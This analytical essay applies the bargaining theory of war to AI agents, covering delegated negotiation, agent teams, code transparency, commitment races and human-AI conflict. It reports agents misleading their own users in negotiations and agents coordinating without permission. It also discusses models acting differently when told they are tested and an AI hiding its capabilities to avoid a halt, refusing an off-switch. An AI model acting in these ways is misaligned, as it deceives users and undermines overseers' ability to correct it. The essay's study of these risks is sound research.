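A side's payoff rose by 13.7% on average when it had a user. The gains were largest when the two sides were only dividing money or settling a price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The gain was not significant in two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently. So users seem to have helped their agents win a larger share more than they helped the two sides find better deals.

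But the agents misled their own users in 14.3% of these negotiations, most often by misreporting the talks or leaving out an important alternative. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. The rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, so it depends heavily on the model. When the user answered every question with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain in payoff disappeared, but agents still misled the user in 8.6% of negotiations. The misconduct did not measurably benefit the side that committed it.

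A user who relies on an agent's false report is in a position like that of the Israeli government in Lake's example, and could reject a settlement that both principals would prefer to a conflict. Even an agent that understands the situation perfectly can cause waste if its interests differ from its principal's. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) analyses a principal who delegates to a biased agent when only the agent knows the cost of an agreement. Some equilibria lead to immediate agreement and others to inefficient delay.

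### When do copies act as one?

Copies of a model act as one party only if they have the same goal, and giving them the same instruction doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a firm uses two copies of an agent to buy parts for two factories, and tells each to maximise its own factory's profit. A supplier has one truckload left, which is worth $50,000 to either factory, and would sell it for as little as $30,000. A single buyer might pay about $40,000. The two copies will bid against each other until the price is close to $50,000. If both aimed to maximise the firm's total profit, neither would gain by outbidding the other.

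Copies with the same goal can still act differently if they have different information. One copy might rule out a concession in the morning, and another might offer it in the afternoon after newer sales figures arrive. A shared record of the talks would prevent much of this. Copies can also differ by chance, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If the least that A's agent will accept varies between 0.5 and 0.6 from copy to copy, B could negotiate with many copies and sign with the one that will accept the least. A could avoid this by letting only one copy make binding offers.

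Context can make copies act differently even when they have the same goal and information. Pan and colleagues kept the games and the users' preferences fixed, but the same models bargained harder when a user was present. Discussion can also change what copies do, as Barkett and colleagues found with o4-mini.

### Teams with different roles

Many teams deliberately give their members different jobs, and the rule for combining their decisions affects the bargaining range. Suppose A's team has three agents that review any settlement for finance, legal risk and operations. They will accept no less than 0.45, 0.5 and 0.65 of the prize, respectively. If two votes are enough, the team will accept 0.5, but if each agent has a veto, it will hold out for 0.65. If B's agents also have vetoes and will concede no more than 0.6, the two teams will fight, although both principals would prefer any split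 that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting.

Voting has a different weakness when a settlement covers several issues. Suppose the three agents rank proposals X, Y and Z as follows:

- Finance prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Legal prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- Operations prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Suppose A has three agents who vote on proposals X, Y and Z. One majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and another prefers Z to X. Whichever proposal B accepts, two of A's agents would vote to replace it. Jackson and Morelli point out that such cycles can make a country difficult or impossible to bargain with, even if everyone in it is rational. A team of AI agents would have the same problem unless its designers fixed the order of votes or gave one agent the final decision.

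Members of a team may also have goals that nobody assigned to them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that designers of earlier systems could assume all the agents shared an objective, but that training can now produce agents that covertly pursue their own goals. If an agent that gathers information wants something different from the agent that negotiates, its reports become less useful. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that claims nobody can check convey less information the further apart the two parties' interests are. Pan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues, which found that delegating tasks through teams of agents increased undesirable behaviour.

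Agents can also coordinate more than their principal wants. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated without permission in July. Such a group may be closer to a unitary actor than its designers intended, but its principal does not direct it, so an opponent who bargained with the principal would be dealing with the wrong party.

### Which deployments come closer than a state does?

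The clearest case of a single actor is one agent with one stated goal, all the relevant information and the authority to sign an agreement. Liang and Xu tested purchasing agents of this kind. Such an agent doesn't have to satisfy voters or rival ministries. The theorist still has to use the costs that the agent's instructions and training make it count, which may be lower than the costs its principal would bear.

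A group of copies of an AI agent can act almost like a single actor if they all work for the same total result, share their records and let one copy make the offers. A government can rarely arrange its ministries this way, because officials have their own careers and constituencies. But the designers have to score the copies correctly, because a small change, such as ranking them against each other, could turn them into rivals.

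An agent whose user must approve every deal is less unified than one that can make deals alone, and the difference depends on how honestly it reports to the user. A team of agents with separate goals and vetoes is probably no closer to a unitary actor than a state is. A government advised by AI in a crisis would probably be no more unified either, because ministers, generals and voters would still disagree, and each ministry might have its own agent, instructed to serve that ministry's interests.

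## What changes if agents can prove their commitments and reveal their inner workings?

The bargaining theory's two main explanations for war are that one side can't prove what it knows or can't bind itself to a promise. States have few ways around either limit. AI agents may have more, because they are software that others could in principle copy, read and test. Clifton suggests that advanced agents could let rivals inspect copies of them until the rivals understood the agents' commitments. If that worked, it would remove the cause of most wars in the theory's models.

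### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. With the payoffs used earlier, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, each gets 3. A player who switched to a different program would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, and the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

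The same device could remove the advantage of striking first. In the earlier example, that advantage was so large that no division kept both sides from attacking. Suppose A wins with probability 0.6 if both attack at once. Each side could submit a program that accepts a split of 0.6 to 0.4 if the other program is identical, and otherwise attacks. If B instead submitted a program that attacks, both would attack and B would expect 0.3 instead of 0.4. If A did so, it would expect 0.5 instead of 0.6.

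Tennenholtz's rule is brittle, because it defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that look for proofs instead. One of them defects unless it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate when the search limit is large enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. If a short enough proof existed that they cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, and a theorem in logic by Martin Löb uses this fact to show that such a proof does exist.

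The outcome depends on whether a program needs proof to cooperate or proof to defect. Duclaux and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. When it meets the more suspicious program, it cooperates and the other defects, however long both search for proofs. Each program follows the other's rule with cooperation and defection swapped, so they must make opposite choices. Nobody can exploit the suspicious program, so it must be the one that defects.

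These results assume that each program sees the exact code that will act, that both programs finish running, and that any proof they find is correct. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Revealing a secret in return for a promise

Proof could also prevent wars caused by uncertainty about strength. In the earlier example where only B knew whether it was strong or weak, some risk of war was unavoidable because a weak B could claim to be strong. If B can prove its strength, the two sides can divide the prize according to the true odds of winning. A then gets 0.48 on average, compared with 0.38 from fighting, and B gets 0.1 more than it would from war, whether it is strong or weak.

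B may still refuse, because the proof could reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country with a strong army and a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would not risk a sneak attack without knowing which place is weak. But inspectors who came to assess the army would also learn where the weak point was, so the strong country keeps them out. Without knowing the army's strength, the rival may then demand too much and start a war.

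DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure depend on a promise. Each side chooses a device that reveals that side's private information only to a device that has already bound the other side to the agreed settlement. If the other side chooses any other device, the first device reveals nothing and punishes that side. They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome in equilibrium, provided that each party expects at least as much as it could get while being punished. That includes outcomes with no waste, which traders who cannot prove their valuations generally cannot reach, as Myerson and Satterthwaite had shown.

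The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The parties start with the same beliefs about what the secrets might be.
- Each party can prove its secret, and nobody can fake a proof.
- The devices are binding, and each can respond to exactly which devices the others chose.
- The parties share a source of random numbers that they all trust.

The first assumption excludes the kind of disagreement that Kirshner considers normal among experts. The theorem also shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, and the parties still have to settle on it.

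Clifton suggests that agents could reveal less by copying themselves, letting the copies inspect one another, and having them report back only what the agents need to reach a bargain. A rival would then not learn about any weak point its copy found.

### Building a joint successor

Two agents could also build a third agent whose goal is to carry out their treaty, an arrangement Clifton calls a "value handshake". If the third agent controlled both sides' resources, neither side could break the treaty.

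This proposal is unproven, and it seems to require at least that both sides can check the successor's goal and can hand over control without leaving either side vulnerable during the transfer. An agent that gave up its weapons first would have to trust its rival to do the same, so the original commitment problem would remain.

### Why the abilities may come too late

Clifton gives three reasons why agents might still fight over secrets and promises:

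- Competition may leave no time. Agents that are opaque to each other might be able to design more transparent successors, but an agent that stops to do so could fall behind a rival that doesn't.
- The abilities may arrive in the wrong order. AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design successors or examine a rival's inner workings. They would then be little better than people at solving these problems.
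- Some secrets may be too complex to disclose. The only way to learn how willing a very complex party is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it, and its rival might be unable to check that it had disclosed the truth.

The second reason seems closest to the present situation, because developers already let agents act with little supervision but cannot prove what those agents will do.

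### Can anyone verify what a neural network will do?

The theorems concern programs whose behaviour another program can work out from their code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and there is no known method to prove from those numbers that the model will keep a treaty. The model's principal could also change its instructions after the inspection.

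Even a perfect proof about an agent's code might not make its commitments credible. Clifton's 2020 agenda describes two robots that play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the program controls which button the other presses. Clifton calls this a "credibility gap". If a government published its agent's code, rivals would have similar doubts about whether the agent controlled the government's missiles.

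Testing, the obvious substitute for proof, may achieve little. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, the gains from reading code disappear. Leaving aside random strategies, the stable outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, so both sides defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

An agent can pass every test and still behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover. Tests deter cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from the real situation. This is a concern with current models, which judged the same wars differently when told they were being tested for alignment.

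There are partial ways around the problem. A language model could write a short program to act for it, so a rival would only need to understand the program. A smart contract, which is code that makes payments automatically when its conditions are met, could hold money that an agent would lose by breaking its word. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' strategies. This lacks the certainty of a proof, but may be good enough when the stakes are modest.

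### When both sides commit

Agents that overcome all these obstacles can still fight if they make incompatible commitments, with each side binding itself to a demand without knowing the other's.

In the game of Chicken described earlier, each side gets 0 if both yield. If only one yields, it gets −1 and the other gets 1, and a crash costs each side 10. Now suppose that each side can commit irrevocably to going straight, and that a side which doesn't commit will yield. If an agent thinks the other has committed with probability q, then on average:

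- Committing is worth (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q.
- Yielding is worth −q.

Committing is therefore better whenever q is below 10%, so two agents who both think q is that low will commit and crash, even though neither is hiding its strength or costs and both keep their word.

A worse crash makes agents more careful but does not remove the danger. If each side loses 100 in a crash, committing is worthwhile only when q is below 1%, but two agents that each estimate q to be below that will still commit and crash.

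Reading each other's code doesn't solve this either. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The first time slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, and the second slot reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and both get nothing if the assistants choose different slots.

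One possible program insists on its principal's favourite slot but gives way to a stubborn program, meaning one that always insists on the other slot. A stubborn program can therefore exploit it. Suppose each principal expects to face either this flexible program or a stubborn one. The stubborn program earns 3 against the flexible one and nothing against another stubborn one, while always giving way earns 1. If both principals think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other's program is flexible, both will submit stubborn programs and the meeting will not happen. This can occur even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because the principals have to choose them beforehand.

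### Races to commit first

An agent that commits early and visibly can win without a crash. If A throws away its steering wheel while B watches, B's best reply is to swerve, so A gets 1 and B gets −1. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit as soon as possible. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has called this a commitment race. The danger is that both will commit before either sees the other do so, or before they have thought about what they are committing to.

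Clifton points out that transparency can discourage or encourage commitments. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device under construction and avoid building its own. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Human law limits some of these tactics. For example, a blackmailer can't normally ask the courts to jail him if he fails to carry out his threat. AI agents with their own commitment devices might face no such limit.

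One remedy is for an agent to threaten to fight unless it gets a particular fair split, rather than everything. In one equilibrium of Chicken, each side commits one time in ten and expects a payoff of −0.1, so both would prefer any settlement worth more than that. But two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness would still clash. Clifton suggests that they could instead commit to a longer bargaining procedure, or agree in advance to bargain again if their first commitments conflict.

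### Agreeing in advance on a fallback

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements for people who delegate decisions to agents. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. For example, two sides could keep the same demands but tell their agents to replace any war with a lottery that gives each side the same odds of winning, without having to estimate how likely war was.

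DiGiovanni and colleagues build this into programs that renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides pressed their original demands. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they stick to their demands. In the scheduling example, two assistants with conflicting demands could fall back on the third slot, which gives each principal 1 instead of nothing.

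They prove that a principal always has some program of this kind that it can use without expecting to lose, provided it is certain that the other side won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If B demanded more on seeing that A was willing to renegotiate, A might do better with a program that wasn't.

The two sides could still disagree about which improvement to choose, so the original bargaining problem partly returns. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. Under similar assumptions, each side then has no reason to refuse an arrangement that guarantees both at least the worst payoff they could get in any outcome without waste. In Chicken, this guarantee limits each side's possible loss to 1 instead of 10.

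The guarantee is much less useful in the basic model of war. Within the bargaining range, the worst settlement for A gives it 0.5 and the worst for B gives it 0.3, which is what each expects from fighting. The agents might still agree to replace war with a lottery, but this theorem does not ensure that they will. The remedy therefore seems most useful when a conflict would be far worse for both sides than giving in.

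The theorems also assume that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly and have all agreed to use such programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave relaxing these assumptions to later work.

### Making threats less harmful

A surrogate goal is a more limited safeguard. Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob could give his agent the extra goal of preventing the competitor from burning $100. The competitor can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the competitor burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

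This works only if the competitor believes that the agent cares equally about both threats. If the agent gave in less often to the money-burning threat, the competitor would go back to threatening to run adverts. Even then, a surrogate goal only spares the target and doesn't prevent the conflict, since the competitor still burns $100.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. Each scenario paired an ordinary threat with a matching threat to burn money, and the aim was for the model to give in to both equally often. Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training on examples and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model detects a money-burning threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and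 then answers the translation in a separate conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

The researchers also checked whether models started protecting money from fire when nobody was making a threat. In these cases, the models' choices shifted by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-step method, about 9 points after training, and more than 10 points with a simple prompt when the models answered without reasoning.

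The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and they could only give in or refuse. The study does not show that threateners would switch to the harmless threat, because no agent on the other side chose which threat to make. A more basic problem is that in early trials even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake a pizza, as readily as to real ones. A bargaining theorist would not expect this, and the researchers had to tell the models not to do it.

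### Experiments with agents that can commit

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on commitment, which used agents trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan is binding if all of them commit; otherwise, they all choose freely.

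In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it almost every time. The same agents learned to defect when no joint plan was in force, as did agents trained independently with no way to commit. In another game, an agent could gain 2 only by making the other lose 1, so no agreement about a single round could benefit both. Once the agents could commit to plans covering several rounds, they learned to take turns.

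This is what the theory predicts if the inability to commit causes the conflict. But the experimenters' software enforced every promise, so the agents never had to prove that they would keep one. A plan also took effect only if everyone accepted it, which made incompatible commitments impossible.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can use each other's code. The researchers gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. An agent that relied on such readings would still misjudge about one program in eight.

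They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 play each other over ten rounds, writing a new program for each round. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types became more common, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the plain payoff-maximisers displaced both.

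The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. Repeated play can sustain cooperation without transparency, so it may explain much of the cooperation here.

### The same theory or a new one?

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that game-theoretic rationality may describe advanced computer agents better than it describes humans. This seems only partly right for agents that can make binding commitments and prove what they know. The bargaining theory correctly identifies which conflicts such agents could avoid, as Zhu and colleagues' experiment illustrates, but it explains much less about the conflicts that remain.

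If agents can prove their commitments and reveal their inner workings, there are too many equilibria for the theory to predict which one they will choose. In the basic model, a suitable pair of programs could support any split between 0.5 and 0.7. The remaining conflicts happen when agents guess wrongly about each other's commitments, whereas Fearon's model assumes that they play in equilibrium. To predict a crash in Chicken, a theorist would need to know what each agent expects the other to do, who can commit first, and what fallback each has.

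If agents can prove their commitments and reveal their inner workings, the bargaining theory seems to become a different theory with the same roots. It still explains why parties miss a settlement that both would prefer, but more through beliefs and timing than through secrets and broken promises.

The ordinary theory should still apply to agents that have only some of these abilities, and such agents might be more dangerous than agents with none. In the basic model, A's demand of 0.9 carries a 30% risk of war only because A does not make a better offer after B refuses. If A can bind itself to a final demand but B can't prove its cost of fighting, A can take that gamble. Clifton similarly warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to threaten each other more often, and so increase total losses from conflict.

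## What happens when power shifts fast or one side is human?

Binding commitments could also avert preventive wars, which are a risk when one side is gaining power quickly. In a preventive war, the side that expects to grow weaker attacks while it is still strong. (In a pre-emptive war, a side attacks because it thinks the other is about to.) The political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive wars are mainly about power and only secondarily about the particular dispute. He finds preventive reasoning in historians' accounts of many decisions to fight.

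### Attacking before the odds get worse

Suppose two sides have a prize worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and a war today would settle who gets both. The declining side would win today with probability 0.7 and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so war today is worth 1.3 to it. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get today is all of today's prize. Tomorrow the rising side will make a final demand that leaves the declining side only what war would be worth to it then.

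If the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.5, war tomorrow is worth 0.4 to it. Peace is then worth up to 1.4, more than war today, so peace holds. If its chance falls to 0.3, peace is worth at most 1.2, less than war today, so it attacks. This happens even though neither side is biased or has private information. If the rising side also loses 0.1 by fighting, war today is worth 0.5 to it, and both sides would do better if the declining side got 1 today and 0.4 tomorrow. But tomorrow the rising side could demand 0.8 and get it, so it cannot credibly promise to leave the declining side 0.4.

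Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars. Bargaining fails if power shifts so far and so fast that one day's concessions cannot make up for the declining side's loss. The result also depends on who will set the terms tomorrow. In the example, the rising side could get 0.6 by fighting, so it can credibly promise only the other 0.4. If the declining side could make the final demand, it would get that 0.4 and peace would hold.

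Raising the declining side's cost of war makes an attack today less attractive, but it also reduces what the rising side has to leave the declining side tomorrow, so it helps less than one might expect. In the example, the declining side attacks unless its cost reaches 0.4. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) similarly concludes that only a sufficiently high cost to the declining side prevents the war.

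Economic growth seldom shifts power between states this fast. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls such shifts "exceedingly rare". Most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make, according to *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013). The paper shows that the threat of preventive war deters a state from making such an investment if its rival can see it. In the example, the rising side would get a total of 0.7 if it didn't arm, 0.5 if it armed openly and provoked a war, and 1.1 if it armed in secret. In that last case, the declining side would accept 0.7 today, expecting 0.6 tomorrow, and would then have to settle for 0.2. A state that fears this may attack without firm evidence that its rival is arming.

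### States racing for powerful AI

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to a future in which other states expect the United States to develop powerful AI first and fear that it would use the AI to end their independence. Patell and Guest doubt that AI would necessarily give one state so much power, but a rival that believed it would might attack. In their model, only the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the United States gains an overwhelming advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Spending money up front cannot reassure the rival, because an aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from avoiding war and so would spend just as much. A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint, such as losing US-owned AI chips kept in another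 country, can work, but only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from dominance. A later government might also value dominance more than the present one. A rival for which conquest would be ten times as bad as war will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that a restrained government will give way to one that the penalty would not deter. Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier if rivals are unsure that such an advantage is possible or that the United States would get it first.

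### Goldstein's case for expecting war between AI and humanity

In an article in *AI and Society*, Goldstein applies the theory to a conflict between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Humans are the declining side because AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to design their own successors. Sudden gains are especially dangerous because they leave rational parties less room to bargain than gradual shifts do.

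Some settlements would shift power. An AI would be weaker in the next negotiation if it agreed to an off-switch, for example, and stronger if humans let it improve itself. Goldstein therefore expects compromise on these issues to be unusually difficult.

Unlike most declining powers, humans may be able to stop the shift in power without a war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a choice between halting AI development and letting it continue. In the model, humans halt development if they expect a worse deal later, even when both sides could gain from continuing. If the AI can bind itself to later terms, humans halt only when no later deal would be better for both sides.

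The possibility of a halt also gives a capable AI a reason to hide its abilities. In Mohseni's model, it hides them if it would lose less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, as long as highly capable AIs are not too common. This holds whether or not the AI shares human goals, so concealment is not evidence of hostility. Humans are then like Debs and Monteiro's declining state, which cannot see whether its rival is arming.

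Goldstein's second argument is that the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. Humans and AI have never fought a war, scores on AI tests are a poor measure of military strength, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. He recognises that an outcome can be hard to forecast without the two sides forecasting it differently, so he adds that they may analyse evidence differently, that both have reason to bluff, and that many humans may assume AIs will always be docile and so treat a human victory as certain.

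Of his three reasons, only bluffing fits easily with his assumption that the parties are rational. Fey and Ramsay showed that mutual optimism about winning cannot cause a war between rational parties who start from the same beliefs. The other two reasons require either mistakes or different starting beliefs. Those reasons may well be realistic, but they make this part of his argument less purely rationalist than the part about power shifts.

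### Where would a war stop?

Goldstein's third argument is about how far a war would escalate. In his example, each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war, and 0.1 if both choose total war. If they choose differently, the side that chose total war gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Limited war is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to choose it too.

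Human enemies often form this expectation with the help of focal points, options that stand out to both sides without discussion. Schelling's examples include coastlines, national borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. A focal point usually works best if it applies to both sides. For instance, each side can spare the other's cities in the hope that its own will be spared.

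An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating substitutes. Humans could publish a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, or give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

He classes missing focal points as a commitment problem, but they are better described as a coordination problem. In his example, neither side gains by breaking a limit that the other respects, because it would get 0.3 instead of 0.4. Powell notes that Fearon proposed coordination as a further explanation of war, but considers it weak unless someone can explain why the parties would end up in the worse equilibrium. A lack of focal points could plausibly explain this, though it accounts better for the escalation of a war than for its outbreak.

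### Would irrational parties be safer?

Goldstein calls his analysis a "worst-case scenario" because war can happen even if both sides play their best strategy. It is the worst case only if irrational parties are less likely to fight, which depends on the mistake they make. In the two-period example, a declining side that doesn't notice the shift keeps the peace and ends up with 0.9 instead of 1.3. But a declining side that expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3, when it will fall only to 0.5, starts a war that rational parties would have avoided.

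In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang tested a similar game with students in China. A rising player could offer up to 10 tokens in each of two stages, and a declining player could accept or fight for all 20. In the main version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80% to 30%, and fighting cost each player 5 tokens. Fighting immediately was therefore worth 11 tokens, more than the 10 the rising player could credibly offer. The table shows how often declining players fought in the first stage.

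| Version | Value of fighting at once | Prediction | Fought at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 11 | Always | 56.6% |
| Chance of winning starts at 70% | 9 | Never | 41.0% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | Always | 71.8% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | Never | 26.8% |
| Second offer is binding | 11 | Never | 44.3% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | Always | 28.9% |
| Same pair plays all 20 rounds | 11 | Always | 37.4% |

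In the first five versions, the theory correctly predicts which changes make war more or less common, but its predictions of how often war happens are far off. People avoided many wars that rational players would have fought, but they also fought many that rational players would have avoided. If Goldstein is right that rational parties would often fight in a conflict between AI and humanity, human irrationality might make that conflict somewhat safer. Human irrationality would make war more likely in situations where rational parties would settle.

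The stakes were only a few yuan per round, so the attack rates are weak evidence about real wars. The more interesting result is that chat roughly halved the rate of attack, although nothing the players said was binding. Players who could chat often settled on an equal split, either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. These players shared a focal point, which Goldstein fears humans and AIs would lack.

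### Would AI systems form a party at all?

The theory needs two sides that can each accept a settlement and keep it. Critics object that neither AI systems nor humans are likely to act as one party. Goldstein replies that AI systems could build something like a government in steps, starting with strikes against companies that use them and moving on to pooled money, shared decisions and mutual protection. He adds that they could fight without a government, as rebels do in civil wars.

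The second reply shows that large-scale violence is possible, but it doesn't show that the bargaining theory would describe it well. If thousands of AI systems fight without common leadership, nobody can accept an offer on their behalf. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied designs so that they find it hard to act together. This would make a united attack less likely but, for the same reason, make a general settlement harder to reach.

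A settlement could also break down as the AI population changes. Mohseni considers AIs that multiply faster if they keep more resources. Suppose cooperative AIs leave humans 20% of the resources they control, while others leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncooperative AIs and confiscate 30% of their resources, those AIs lose 15% on average. That is less than the 20% they keep by not sharing, so the uncooperative AIs spread.

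Humans may not bargain as a single side either. If several groups of people can supply what an AI needs, the AI can make them compete until each group gets no more than it would without a deal.

### Would a much stronger AI bargain?

Goldstein excludes AI systems far stronger than humans, comparing them to people who step on anthills. In the basic model, a side that is certain to lose can still get a share as large as its opponent's cost of fighting. If that cost is only 0.001 of the value in dispute, a bargaining range still exists, but a settlement may be hardly better for the weaker side than defeat.

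Mohseni concludes that humans and AI could reach a peaceful and efficient agreement that leaves humans worse off than they were before AI existed. Suppose a purely self-interested AI would lose 10% of its output without human help, and humans could destroy another 5%. The AI would then leave humans at most 15% of resources. If humans need more than that to be as well off as before, the AI would not accept any agreement that gives them enough. As the AI becomes more capable, any fixed amount of damage that humans can do becomes a smaller share of its output.

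One objection, which Mohseni attributes to Matthew Barnett, is that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that humans lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without taking what they have, but expects an AI with open-ended goals to want their land, energy and materials too. So the disagreement is mostly about what such an AI would want, which bargaining theory cannot settle.

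### Why a mixed pair may fit the theory worse

The standard bargaining model assumes that both sides understand the game in the same way and correctly predict each other's strategies. Two human leaders can draw on their own instincts and a long history of human conflict to predict each other, and two copies of an AI often have the same habits. A human and an AI have less in common, so each may predict the other badly even if both would fit the theory fairly well against their own kind.

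Suppose A in the basic model is an AI that has bargained mostly with other AIs, and B is a human. War is worth 0.3 to B, but B resents any share below 0.4 and would rather fight than accept it. If A is used to opponents that accept 0.3, it will demand 0.7 and cause a war. If A understood people, it would demand 0.6, and B would accept. Such errors seem likely, since leading models already appear to overestimate how far people reason in the guessing game described earlier.

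*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a situation in which humans choose whether to trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI has a strong enough incentive to fight, conflict is the only equilibrium. Otherwise, peace and mutual attack can both be equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other, so fear alone could start a conflict. Goldstein adds that AI systems may act so quickly that humans have to respond in haste, which makes mistakes more likely.

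Predicting the other side may be harder for humans than for AI agents. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they probably know which offers people find insulting and which limits people observe in war. Humans have no comparable record of how AI systems behave. They can learn from experience with a particular model, but its successor may behave differently, as GPT-5.4 did in the centipede game.
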